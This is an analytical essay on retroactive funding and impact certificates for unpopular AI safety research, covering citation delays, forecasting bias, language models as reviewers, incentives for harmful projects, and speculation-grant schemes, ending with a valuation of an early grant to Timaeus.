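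Over 14 years, highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the 1% most cited articles in their field than comparable articles with no new pairs. But in the first three years, they were less likely to be in that group. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew. Moderately novel articles had a significant advantage only when citations were counted over at least nine years.

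Journal prestige was no better a guide to an article's value. Highly novel articles appeared in journals with an 18% lower Impact Factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles.

Manifund planned to judge the projects in its rounds six months to a year after the investment, whereas the citation study measures time from publication. A researcher who needed a year to do the work would have had no paper to show the first round's judges. LessWrong's review reassesses posts one to two years after publication, which is still within the period when the most novel articles in the study were doing worse than ordinary ones.

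The comparison is imperfect. AI researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them, so recognition may come faster than it did for journal articles in 2001. Judges can also read a paper instead of counting its citations. And Wang and colleagues measured novelty, which isn't the same as unpopularity. Tomas's theorem might cite exactly the same journals as the work it refutes, and it would then count as conventional by their measure.

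Waiting also solves only part of the problem. About 1% of articles overall became top hits, and the odds were 40% higher for highly novel ones, so roughly 1.4% of those did. A judge who paid only for novelty would mostly buy work that never had much influence.

Some research goes unrecognised for much longer than 14 years. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists recognised their importance only in 1900. People who study citations call such papers "sleeping beauties". At a discount rate of 10%, a promise of $1 million in 34 years is worth about $39,000 today, so the prospect of a retroactive reward could have raised little money for Mendel's experiments. Famous cases also don't show how many equally good papers nobody ever rediscovered.

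### Do early results predict later ones?

A judge who can't wait has to infer a project's lasting value from its early results. Rhys-Bernard's study tested how well people do this. He used seven randomised trials whose researchers had measured the effects once, typically after two years, and were due to report the effects after five to ten years. Nobody could look up the later results yet, so he could collect genuine long-range forecasts and check them within months.

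His main finding for retroactive funding, which Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* quotes, is that forecasters "strongly overestimate" how closely short-run and long-run outcomes are related. The academics, experienced forecasters and members of the public who made the forecasts were all overconfident. The experienced forecasters were better than the academics at giving a range of likely effects, but their single best guesses were no more accurate. A later version of the paper, with 511 participants, found that neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks.

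Suppose the true correlation between a project's early and lasting success is 0.3, but a judge believes it is 0.8. After six months, one project is two standard deviations above average and another is half a standard deviation below. To predict lasting success, the judge should multiply each early score by 0.3, which gives 0.6 and –0.15, a gap of 0.75. The judge multiplies by 0.8 and gets 1.6 and –0.4, a gap of 2. As a result, the judge gives too much money to the early success and too little to the slow project.

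Investors may make the same mistake. Even those who know that early results are a poor guide can profit from that knowledge only if the funder later pays for the research it missed.

These trials measured the effects of specific programmes on people, and the results may differ for AI research. The link between early and lasting success is probably weaker for theory, but it could be stronger for software tools, since people who adopt one often keep using it.

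Replacing the judges with a statistical formula doesn't remove the problem. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested a method that predicts a programme's long-run effects from several of its short-run ones. Compared with the results of nine long trials in development economics, the predictions tended to be too low. One likely reason is that a programme can have lasting effects through routes that nobody measured early on. A theorem that slowly changes what people work on would have such effects.

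Combining many forecasts seems to help. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was too optimistic but still predicted the results quite well. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. These findings give some support to panels that average their members' opinions. They are less encouraging for contrarian research, which often depends on one confident judge, like the one who wanted to pay $50,000 for Devansh Mehta's project. However, the findings may not apply to technical research, because most members of a panel might not understand Tomas's theorem at all, whereas anyone can understand a description of a job-training programme well enough to guess its effect.

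### Judging more than once

A funder could judge the same work several times. Suppose it reserves $300,000 for a project that succeeds and plans to pay a third after one year, a third after four and a third after nine. At a discount rate of 10%, the three payments are worth about $202,000 to an investor today. The whole sum would be worth about $273,000 if paid after one year and $127,000 if paid after nine.

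If the first judges find no value in the project, the funder could move their third of the money to the next date instead of cancelling it. An investor in a project recognised only in the fourth year would then receive payments worth about $179,000 today, whereas a single verdict after one year would leave them with nothing.

Alexander's offer to buy Mehta's certificates later was a small version of this idea. Unlike the Manifold Community Fund's monthly offers, a schedule like the one above would let certificate holders accept the first payment and still qualify for the others. But the funder would need to set the money aside for nine years, and investors would have to believe it would still be there.

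Standards may also change between verdicts. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that scientists' ratings of early-stage ideas can shift as the norms of their field change. Waiting to judge an unpopular idea is useful partly for this reason, since the field may come to see that it had misjudged the idea. But a later panel might simply be more generous, or might prefer a newly fashionable subject. To check for this, a funder could have each new panel re-rate a few old projects alongside the new ones. If the ratings of all the old projects rise together, the panel is probably more generous, whereas a rise for only one suggests that judges have learned something about it.

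Before Tomas starts, the judges could also record how likely they think his theorem is to be true. Once people accept a surprising result, they often feel that they knew it all along and see little reason to pay for it. A written forecast would make it harder for the judges to dismiss the theorem later as obvious. Platforms that collect forecasts of research results already do something similar for social science.

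### Judges from outside the field

Wang and colleagues found that novel articles were more likely to be highly cited in other fields, though not necessarily in their own. They concluded that panels from a single discipline may not see the full value of novel research.

Specialists can also be unusually harsh. Times Higher Education reported on a study in which evaluators ranked 150 research proposals. Proposals in an evaluator's own specialism dropped about 30 places on average, and very novel proposals dropped by a similar amount. Some of the specialists' harshness could be justified, since they may notice flaws that others miss. The study also looked at proposals, and specialists might be kinder to finished research.

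For alignment research, a funder could divide the evaluation among several groups. Mathematicians with no stake in the popular method could check Tomas's proof, and researchers who build AI systems could check whether its assumptions are realistic. Neither group would necessarily know how much the result matters for safety. Several funders who disagree about which dangers matter most would judge that, and any one of them could decide to pay. It may be hard to find funders with such varied views when a few dozen people make most of the grants.

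A lone funder with unusual views can also be wrong, and contrarian researchers will seek out funders who already agree with them. The separate check of the proof and its assumptions matters because it gives a sympathetic funder a reason to say no.

### Could AI systems do the judging?

Austin Chen of Manifund hopes that language models will make unusual projects easier to price. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference attached an AI-written review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers. A retroactive funder could similarly have a model read every finished project, so obscure work would be less likely to be missed for lack of a nomination.

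*Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) tested three language models on 107,615 biotechnology papers published between 1980 and 2015. The models were better than random selection at finding papers that many patents later cited. Hindsight may have helped, since their training text could include later discussion of the most successful papers. Random selection is also a low standard for comparison.

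Evidence on unconventional work is less encouraging. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compares reviewers' scores with disruption, a measure of whether later papers build on a work instead of on earlier work. Human reviewers and language models both tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers. Replacing a review panel with a model might therefore save a funder money without removing this bias.

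Models also tend not to give extreme scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models rated the novelty of 1,381 research ideas from 1 to 5, and their ratings clustered in the middle. This matters for contrarian work, which needs at least one judge to call it excellent.

One proposed improvement could make valuable unpopular research harder to recognise. *FAME* (2026) reports that language models can't reliably tell high-impact papers from ordinary ones. It introduces a system that scores a paper by how well it fits the direction its field is moving in, and this system predicted impact better in a test on 3,200 papers. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it would probably give Tomas's theorem a low score even if he were right, because the theorem is an argument that the field is moving in the wrong direction.

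Models also differ in which subjects they score highly. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) used two models to score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. One gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells than to surveys and studies of students, which could reflect real differences in quality. The other gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research. Because the two models systematically ranked topics differently, at least one must have been biased.

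Thelwall also notes that models given the full text of a paper don't agree with experts any more closely than models given only the title and abstract. Models may therefore misjudge a theorem whose value depends on assumptions stated only in the body of the paper. He cites evidence that a prompt that isn't worded neutrally can bias the scores towards one school of thought. A funder that began its prompt with its own theory of AI risk might get scores that favour research consistent with that theory.

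Sellers would soon learn what AI judges score highly. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) describes a blind comparison of 32 short research proposals. All four AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point higher than human-written ones, but human reviewers showed no such preference.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a similar problem when AI judges assess novelty. They asked models to generate research questions and compared these with the questions behind highly cited published papers. AI judges usually considered the generated questions more novel, while human experts preferred the published ones and found many of the generated ones narrow.

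Most of these studies tested older models, and newer ones may well be better judges. But newer models could still have the same bias against disruptive work if developers train or test them by how closely they agree with human experts. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) finds that current AI judges of novelty are brittle and advises against using them for decisions with serious consequences.

AI systems could still help with narrower tasks, such as looking for evidence that people use Lena's tool, checking Tomas's proof, or searching for earlier versions of his argument. *Think-Probe-Respond* notes that models' written reasons for their novelty ratings are often close to human reasoning even when the final ratings aren't. A funder might therefore read the reasons and ignore the ratings.

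Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, may also be more useful than the model's assessment of a paper. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), the papers with the highest perplexity received fewer citations at first and were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most dismissed papers. They were also more likely to have had support from DARPA, an American defence agency known for speculative projects, than from the National Institutes of Health.

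A funder can't use high perplexity to choose which of these papers to pay for, since brilliant and worthless work can both be surprising. It could help the funder decide which neglected papers a specialist should read again after a few years. The funder would be wise to keep this use private, because researchers can raise a paper's perplexity by writing it strangely.

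## Does paying only for successes encourage harmful projects?

Paying only for successes can make it profitable to start a project that everyone expects to do more harm than good. The price of an impact certificate can't fall below zero, so investors lose the same amount whether their project achieves nothing or causes a disaster.

Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe the problem in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $100 of good and a 90% chance of doing $100 of harm. Its expected value is 0.1 × $100 – 0.9 × $100, or –$80. But a retroactive funder will pay $100 if it goes well, and investors won't be charged for the harm if it goes badly. The certificates are therefore worth 0.1 × $100, or $10, and anyone who can run the project for less than that has a financial reason to do it.

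On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives his malaria project a 25% chance of side effects that do $100 million of harm. On average, the project does about $20 million more harm than good. Yet investors who put in $1 million can expect $3.75 million back, because there is a 75% chance that the side effects don't occur and the funders pay $5 million for a healthy country.

### Research that others think is dangerous

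Funders sometimes reject an idea because they think it is dangerous rather than likely to fail. This is a particular concern in alignment, where work meant to make AI systems safer may also make them more capable, leaving less time to solve the remaining safety problems.

Suppose Ines wants $100,000 to develop a training method that makes a language model's written reasoning easier for people to check. The method might also help the model solve harder problems. Most informed people give the project a 30% chance of doing $2 million of good overall and a 70% chance of doing $2 million of harm. The project's expected value is −$800,000, but its certificates are worth $600,000 if a funder is certain to pay $2 million for the good outcome.

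That figure holds only if the funder can tell the two outcomes apart. AI companies would probably adopt a method that made their models more capable whether or not it made them safer, and the funder could mistake wide adoption for success. If the funder also paid in half of the harmful cases, the certificates would be worth $1.3 million.

One commenter on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post objected that anyone who wants to advance AI can already raise money by starting a company. Ofer replied that a person who publishes a transformative insight about AI may have no way to profit from it, and that an impact market would provide one. After some argument about whether forum moderators could remove such posts, the commenter eventually agreed with Ofer.

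### One investor is enough

Needing only one backer helps dangerous research as well as contrarian research. When many people could each go ahead with something alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to act, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If fifty investors look at Ines's project and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. The winner's curse has the same cause, but the buyer bears the loss, whereas much of the loss from a harmful project falls on other people.

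Ordinary grants share this weakness, as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge. But with certificates, a harmful project can get funded even if nobody misjudges it. An investor who agrees with all of Ines's critics can still buy her certificates for the 30% chance of a large payment.

It is hard to say how often the curse occurs in practice. When a commenter asked for a real case among people trying to do good, the examples given in reply were a disputed theory about the origin of COVID-19 and one person's failed attempt to interest a billionaire in effective altruism.

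Ofer imagined funders setting aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years. Some projects then go ahead because of the market, and others lose the grants that the $10 million would have paid for. The funders would have judged the projects that lose grants worthwhile in advance, whereas the new projects need only a chance of turning out well. Ofer tentatively thought that the new projects would do more harm than good on average.

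Ofer is right that projects nobody would fund are more likely than others to be harmful, but the size of the effect is unclear. Most of the grant applicants Alexander rejected probably missed out for reasons unrelated to danger. Ofer accepted that an efficient market would also finance valuable work that ordinary funders can't find or assess. But investors have no financial reason to prefer that work to dangerous projects.

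### Judging the risk as it looked at the start

Dawn Drescher, who was helping to build an impact market at the time, had already proposed a remedy. A retroactive funder would estimate both a project's expected value before it began and its actual value afterward, then pay based on the lower figure. Ines's project had an expected value of –$800,000, so its certificates would earn nothing even if it went well.

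Setting prices literally by this rule would also end most risky research. Bob's $10 project, for example, would be worth $100 if it succeeded. A funder who shared the investor's 20% estimate of its chances would have valued it at $20 in advance, and so would pay $20 for a success. The investor would get back $4 on average for every $10 spent. A funder who kept to its original estimate of 1% would pay $1 for a success.

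The rule does much less damage if the funder uses it as a test that a project must pass before the funder pays full price. The funder would ask only whether the project had seemed likely to do more good than harm. The funder considered Bob's idea a poor bet, but its failure would have hurt nobody, so it passes. Mara's method for detecting concealed information probably passes too.

The test is harder on someone like Ines if she was right about the danger. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that she was right, and the method had a 90% chance of doing good, and an 80% chance that her critics were right, and it had only a 30% chance. On these estimates, the project had an expected value of –$320,000 before it began.

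The project then goes well. Ines had predicted this more confidently than her critics, so the funder should now think there is a 43% chance that she was right. At that probability, the project seems to have been worth about $230,000 from the start.

The funder has real evidence that the risk was lower than first estimated, but hindsight bias also lowers its estimate, and it can't easily separate the two effects. If it uses the new estimate, it will sometimes pay people who gambled with other people's safety and were lucky. If it keeps the old one, it can never pay Ines for having seen that her work was safe when others thought it wasn't.

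Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, warns that the longer funders wait to judge a project after its launch, the more likely they are to overlook the disaster that could have happened. People often need that long to recognise the value of unpopular research. Risk estimates written before the project starts would help, but only if the funder treats them as binding.

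Researchers could also get round the test by starting with a safe project and adding the dangerous part later. Drescher's team replied that the certificate would then describe a project that never happened. Ofer thought this could still work if the description was vague, for instance if the certificate covered founding an organisation but didn't specify what the organisation would do.

### What if one funder isn't careful?

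A careful funder can refuse to pay for reckless work, but this doesn't prevent harm if another funder pays. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect simple advice such as "you should buy impact that you like" to spread more easily than a rule about expected value. A certificate's price depends on the highest offer any future buyer might make, so prudent funders can do little to lower it.

Ofer illustrated this with OpenAI, whose founding many effective altruists considered a mistake, though Ofer took no position on whether it was. If investors at the time had seen a 10% chance that somebody would eventually pay $1 billion for the certificates, the certificates would have been worth about $100 million, even if everyone had thought the company would do more harm than good.

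Having many independent funders makes it more likely that at least one will recognise a good unpopular idea, but also that at least one will overlook a danger. If each of five funders has a 20% chance of missing the danger in a reckless project, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pay for it.

The commenter harsimony suggested that funders could also punish people who took part in a harmful project by paying them less for their other work. This would deter only researchers and investors who have other work to sell.

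Refusals can also leave harmless work unfunded, because investors have to allow for the chance that a funder will mistakenly call it reckless. The unpopular idea that cost $100,000 in an earlier example needed a 67% chance of recognition to attract investors. If investors put that chance at 70% but then saw a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken refusal, it would fall to 63%, and the idea would go unfunded.

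### Screening projects before sale

A market can refuse to list dangerous projects. This stops Ines before she does any damage, which no rule about later payment can guarantee. But someone then has to predict a project's effects from its proposal, and certificates were supposed to make that unnecessary. Alexander thinks spotting possible harm is at least somewhat easier than predicting success.

Screening proposals only for serious harm would let through most unpopular ideas, including ones the screeners thought were pointless, but the screeners would still make mistakes. If five of a hundred proposals were dangerous, and the screeners caught four of them but also rejected a tenth of the harmless ones, they would turn away nine or ten harmless projects to stop four dangerous ones. Unusual work would probably suffer most, since screeners have less experience of how it usually turns out.

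Banning whole subjects is simpler, and Drescher's team considered leaving out work on existential risk. That would have excluded Mara along with Ines. Ofer believes that most work with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also has a substantial chance of causing one, so it is hard to judge even whether it does more good than harm. If so, a strict screen would remove most of the alignment research that matters, and a lenient one would let through a lot of dangerous work.

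### Making investors pay for harm

Deposits and insurance are meant to give investors something to lose. Harsimony proposed that everyone in a project put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if it later decided that the project had done more harm than good.

A deposit smaller than the harm can deter a particular project. In the opening example, the certificates are worth $10 and the bad outcome has a 90% chance, so a deposit of just over $11 removes the profit. Ines's investor expects to make $500,000 after costs and has a 70% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit would have to be about $714,000. Even a deposit of that size works only if the funder recognises the harm.

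If every project needed the same deposit, Mara's investor would have to find $714,000 to back $50,000 of harmless research. If the investor could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up the deposit for two years without interest would cost about $124,000. Harsimony acknowledged that large deposits would discourage good but risky projects, and suggested starting low and raising them until few harmful projects remained. Adjusting deposits this way might work for frequent, minor harms, but not for a catastrophe that nobody has a chance to learn from.

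Deposits could instead vary with how dangerous each project is. Another commenter objected that a central body would then have to estimate every project's possible harm in advance, and that researchers would pay according to how dangerous their work looked at first, regardless of what it turned out to do.

The same commenter preferred compulsory insurance. Insurers would estimate the danger beforehand, and a trusted board would decide afterwards how much harm the insurers had to pay for. In the opening example, a fair premium would be 0.9 × $100, or $90, which no investor would pay to get certificates worth $10. A harmless project would need only a small premium, provided an insurer could tell cheaply that it was harmless.

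Researchers would have to buy the insurance before they started. Otherwise they could wait until their projects had turned out well and then insure them for almost nothing. But few researchers yet expect to sell certificates, so few would think of insuring themselves in time. Insurers also have limited funds. An insurer with $1 million that covers a possible $1 billion of damage can lose only the $1 million, so it now has the one-sided payoff that the investor had before.

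Researchers working on Ethereum's funding schemes have considered a related idea, allocation bonds, in which early funders would stake money on their choices and lose it if the projects proved ineffective. dwddao and colleagues worry that such bonds could give too much power to the rich. They still list harm among the unsolved problems, because retroactive funding can reward projects but not penalise them.

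### Would bets against a project help?

Financial markets let doubters profit from a falling price. The Manifold Community Fund's trading system did not, but Ofer showed why allowing it wouldn't solve the problem of harmful projects. If a project has a 10% chance of earning $1 million and will otherwise earn nothing, its certificates are worth $100,000. Someone who bets that they are worth less will lose money on average, however much damage the project is likely to do, because the price reflects only the expected payment, which harm doesn't reduce.

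A doubter could still profit by betting against Ines and then persuading funders not to pay her. Drescher suggested such bets, along with rewards for exposing dangerous projects. But critics of a harmless, unpopular idea could profit the same way, by convincing funders that it was worthless even if it wasn't.

Another suggestion was that critics post their concerns on a public forum that funders would check before paying. Ofer doubted that many would, because people in the movement rarely criticise each other's work in public. Explaining why an experiment is dangerous can also draw attention to the danger.

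### Do grants and start-ups have the same fault?

Drescher and two colleagues replied to the criticism on behalf of Impact Markets, the project they were building. They had spent most of the previous year thinking about what could go wrong, and still believed the project was the most useful work they could do. They pointed out that prize contests don't penalize bad outcomes either, and don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already offer rewards for AI safety papers or for instructions on growing viruses.

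They also thought few investors would put significant money into a project unless it clearly matched what major funders had said they wanted. If they were right, harmful projects would struggle to raise money, but so would the rejected research that certificates were supposed to help fund.

Drescher compared the market to a bazaar whose owner worries about thieves selling stolen goods. Drescher argued that opening the bazaar doesn't increase theft if its security is strict enough to make other bazaars more attractive to thieves. Ofer replied that there was no other large bazaar, because nobody was offering retroactive money on this scale for work on existential risk. Ofer was worried about ordinary researchers and investors, not thieves, and thought they would respond to the new incentive, perhaps without noticing that it had affected their judgement.

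Austin Chen argued that ordinary start-ups already have the same one-sided payoff, and that the final buyers of certificates would at least be trying to do good. Another commenter compared certificates to limited liability, which caps what a company's owners can lose because too few people would otherwise back new ventures.

Someone else answered that start-ups tend to grow if their products are good and stop if the products are bad, and that people they harm can sue. Certificates are most worrying for actions with irreversible effects, such as publishing a dangerous idea. Limited liability makes sense when most of the damage is modest and courts can make someone pay for much of it, but neither condition holds for research that speeds up dangerous AI.

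The comparison with grants is weaker still. A grantmaker who wants to do good may misjudge a danger, but will subtract the expected harm before deciding whether to fund a project. An investor in certificates will do this only if they care about the harm for reasons other than profit.

### Has any trial produced a harmful project?

Impact Markets ran a small prize round for forum posts in 2022 and could hide or delete any certificate. One of the organisers thought the riskiest entry was probably Alexei Turchin's essay on the future of nuclear war, because its speculations might give ideas to people who wanted to cause harm. The organiser hadn't studied the essay closely, and thought it might also be the most valuable entry. Rejecting everything that looked this risky could easily exclude the best work.

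Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had also warned that founding an impact market was a one-sided gamble, because founders could sell certificates for their own work if the market did well. They wanted only prospective grants to fund the work of founding a market. The organisers promised not to enter their own certificates in contests they judged, but kept accepting other people's entries about impact markets, partly to reward solutions to the problems.

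By 2023, Drescher had moved to GiveWiki, a site that ranks donors by the success of the projects they support. Its staff review every project and remove any that seem harmful. Evaluators can also give a harmful project a negative score, based on what they would pay to undo it, so backing one can lower a donor's rank. But only the top donors win prizes, so a donor at the bottom has no prize to lose. Drescher regarded serious harm as a "black swan" risk and dropped certificates for other reasons, including legal costs and a shortage of funders.

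Manifund's 2023 round was limited to forecasting, where it is hard to do much damage. In announcing the 2024 round, Astral Codex Ten promised to remove projects that risked severe harm and to encourage the final buyers not to pay for anything they thought could have caused harm. It called AI safety especially dangerous in this respect.

Some projects on the subject passed the screen, including AI Safety Tokyo and Cameron Jones's public Turing test. The Turing test passed even though knowing which prompts make a model seem most human could help fraudsters as well as researchers. The organisers don't seem to have published how many projects they removed as too dangerous.

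Alexander had declined to fund the novels for students in Bangalore because he feared angering people, but investors paid for them. This may have been a mild case of the unilateralist's curse.

No published account of the 2023 or 2024 round describes a project that did serious harm. This is weak evidence that certificates are safe, because the two rounds together funded only thirty projects, most of them small. If one project in fifty did serious harm, a group of thirty would contain no such projects about 55% of the time. Manifund also required 2024 investors to give their winnings to charity. That rule may have attracted people who cared about the effects of what they funded, so the round is a poor test of how profit-seekers would behave.

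The promise about final buyers remains untested, since none of them is publicly known to have judged the 2024 certificates.

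## Can early backers be repaid without certificates?

A large funder can repay early backers without certificates by adding to their grant budgets when it agrees with their choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on risks from AI, has run such a scheme since 2022. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders give together, launched another in 2026. Both repay backers within months, which is quick enough to help a project start but usually too soon to know whether an unpopular idea was right.

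The schemes respond to a common problem in charitable giving. Suppose two foundations are each willing to pay $100,000 for the same project. If one pays, the other can spend its $100,000 on something that nobody else would fund. Each foundation therefore has a reason to wait, and the project may go unfunded for months. Lightcone Commons contrasts this with investing in companies, where people want to be first because early investors get the most equity for their money.

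An early investor in a successful company can sell the shares and back several more companies, but a donor who gives $100,000 to a successful project gets none of it back to give again. Impact certificates were supposed to fix this, but Manifund found them too complicated for small rounds. Giving early backers a larger budget after they choose well is simpler, because nobody has to sell anything.

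### How speculation grants work

Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, which let people called speculators direct some of his giving before the fund's main grant round. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. The speculators had about $4 million between them at first. By February 2025, about 40 speculators had a combined $20 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*).

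Speculators never receive the money themselves. Each budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, and the fund can pay a project as soon as a week after it applies. The fund explains the rest with an imaginary speculator, Alice, who starts with $200,000:

1. Alice recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. The fund pays it, and her budget falls to $150,000.
2. In the next main round, Tallinn's advisers estimate how much good each dollar does, compared with the best dollar he grants in that round. They decide that Beta's $50,000 is worth as much as $33,000 spent in the best way. If Alice is one of the advisers, the fund ignores her scores.
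3. Tallinn chooses how much to put back into the speculators' budgets overall. In the example he chooses three times the estimated value of their grants, so Alice gets 3 × $33,000, or $99,000.
4. Her budget is now $249,000, which is $49,000 more than she started with.

The institute keeps the early $50,000 whatever the advisers recommend. If they recommend giving it $80,000, the fund pays the remaining $30,000. If they recommend only $20,000, the institute doesn't have to return any money, though a poor evaluation could hurt its reputation and Alice's.

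At Tallinn's rate in the example, Alice gets her whole $50,000 back if the advisers think the grant did at least a third as much good as the best alternative. If they consider it worthless, she gets nothing back and has $150,000 left to direct, but she loses none of her own money. Tallinn could also choose a lower rate, and even some good grants would then shrink a speculator's budget. The fund describes this as its default practice but doesn't promise to follow it.

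*Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the 2023 announcement of a related programme, describes a similar arrangement. The programme let some evaluators pay urgent applicants immediately, then raised or lowered the evaluators' budgets according to how much value the organisers thought the grants had produced.

### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who sold a share in his party organising to Christiano and Grace in 2015, helped design the software for speculation grants. He also opened a version to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators, who earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%.

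Donors who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose one donor has $2 million for the round and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. The smaller donor pays $40,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger pays $60,000. The larger donor pays the last $50,000 alone. This removes most of the advantage of waiting, though a donor could still pretend to be less interested so that the other pays more.

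Projects that can't wait for a round can apply to direct grantors, who can spend their donor-funded budgets without anyone else's agreement. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. By default, a good choice therefore only restores the grantor's budget, whereas Alice's choice enlarged hers. Habryka encourages donors to enlarge the budgets of grantors who chose especially well, and to refund part of a grant that nearly qualified.

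Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, and Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants. Habryka had expected donors to give $15–25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He planned only limited use of direct grants at first, so the first round is a weak test of repayment.

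### Whose opinion does a backer have to predict?

Alice can best enlarge her budget by choosing work that Tallinn's advisers will like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges this, but also lets her spend some or all of the budget on work they are unlikely to value.

Suppose Alice gives $50,000 to Mara, the researcher with an odd idea for detecting when a language model conceals information. The advisers think the grant is worth only $5,000. At the same rate as before, Alice gets $15,000 back, so her budget falls by $35,000. Starting from $200,000, she could make five grants like this before she had too little left for a sixth. A profit-seeking investor who expected no funder to buy Mara's certificates wouldn't back her even once. Speculators are therefore freer than such investors to act on their convictions, but those who do lose influence to colleagues who share the advisers' taste.

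The advisers reassess Mara's project in the next main round, perhaps before she has any results that could change their minds. If they disliked her plan in March, they will probably still dislike it in July. Speculation grants therefore work more like an advance on a prospective grant than like retroactive funding. Lightcone Commons holds a round every three months and hopes to move to monthly rounds, which would leave even less time to produce evidence.

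Predicting what a large funder will support can also be easy. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for people applying for technical AI safety grants, lists 21 research areas. It marks the funder's favourites with a star and topics that face a high bar with a dagger. A backer who wanted repayment from this funder could start with the starred topics, where the backer's own judgment adds the least.

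Repayment could even draw money away from unpopular work. At present, a small donor who expects Coefficient Giving to fund a project has good reason to give elsewhere. When Manifund revived the subject in 2026, one commenter suggested that large funders refund earlier donors. If a small donor gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, $50,000 of the later grant would go back to the donor. The commenter wanted donors to look for projects that the large funder would support anyway, since small donors can often move faster. This would help popular projects start sooner, but unpopular ones would benefit only if donors spent their refunds on them.

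Some features of the two schemes help unusual ideas. Tallinn has a record of choosing advisers who disagree with one another and giving them a lot of freedom. Habryka's examples of the resulting grants range from research on ageing to a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. Predicting what such a group will fund is different from predicting the average opinion in AI safety. On Lightcone Commons, nobody can veto a grant, so a single evaluator with enough money to direct could get Mara's early backer repaid. This also means nobody can stop a grant they consider dangerous.

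But that evaluator may have little reason to repay the backer. If Mara needed $50,000 and already has it, allocating another $50,000 to her only refills the backer's budget. When a popular project wants $500,000, the refund is a small part of the cost of helping it grow, but when a small project is already finished, the refund is the entire cost and buys the evaluator nothing new. Each evaluator would prefer that another pay, which is the original problem.

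There is some evidence that speculators back work the main round wouldn't. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted $2.51 million given beyond what its main process recommended, though this included a grant Tallinn made to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $0.59 million for speculation grants alone, compared with $34.33 million in recommendations. The fall might mean that speculators had become better at finding good projects or at predicting the advisers. We can't tell from either total whether the extra money went to unpopular ideas or to weak ones.

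### What was the early bet on Timaeus worth?

In 2026 Manifund used one of its own grants to illustrate what early donors lose by not owning a share in the projects that succeed. Timaeus, a research group, began in 2023 with a six-month plan to work on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,000 that August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later in the year, and total donations for 2023 were $599,700.

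Larger grants followed, including $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund credited Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, because Geoffrey Irving, another founder, might deserve much of the credit.

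The calculation compares this share with the money Timaeus raised in 2023:

- 20% × $160 million = $32 million
- $32 million / $599,700 = 53
- $143,000 × 53 = $7.6 million

By this measure, the regrantors' stake would be worth more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had received in total.

The calculation treats Timaeus as a company that sold the same fraction of itself every year, so the amount it raised each year is proportional to its valuation. But a company usually raises money by issuing new shares, which leaves earlier investors with a smaller fraction. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the three following years, a 2023 investor would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the original stake. The table shows how much the result depends on this dilution and on the share of credit.

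| Share of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | Multiple of the 2023 donations | Value of the $143,000 | Value after dilution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13 | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 10% | 27 | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | 53 | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | 133 | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

For this one bet to cover Manifund's whole regranting budget, Timaeus needs about 14% of the credit without dilution, or about 27% with it. The method is unfair to the regrantors in one respect, because it gives them the same price as the Survival and Flourishing Fund even though they paid first. A real investor would probably have got a better deal for paying first.

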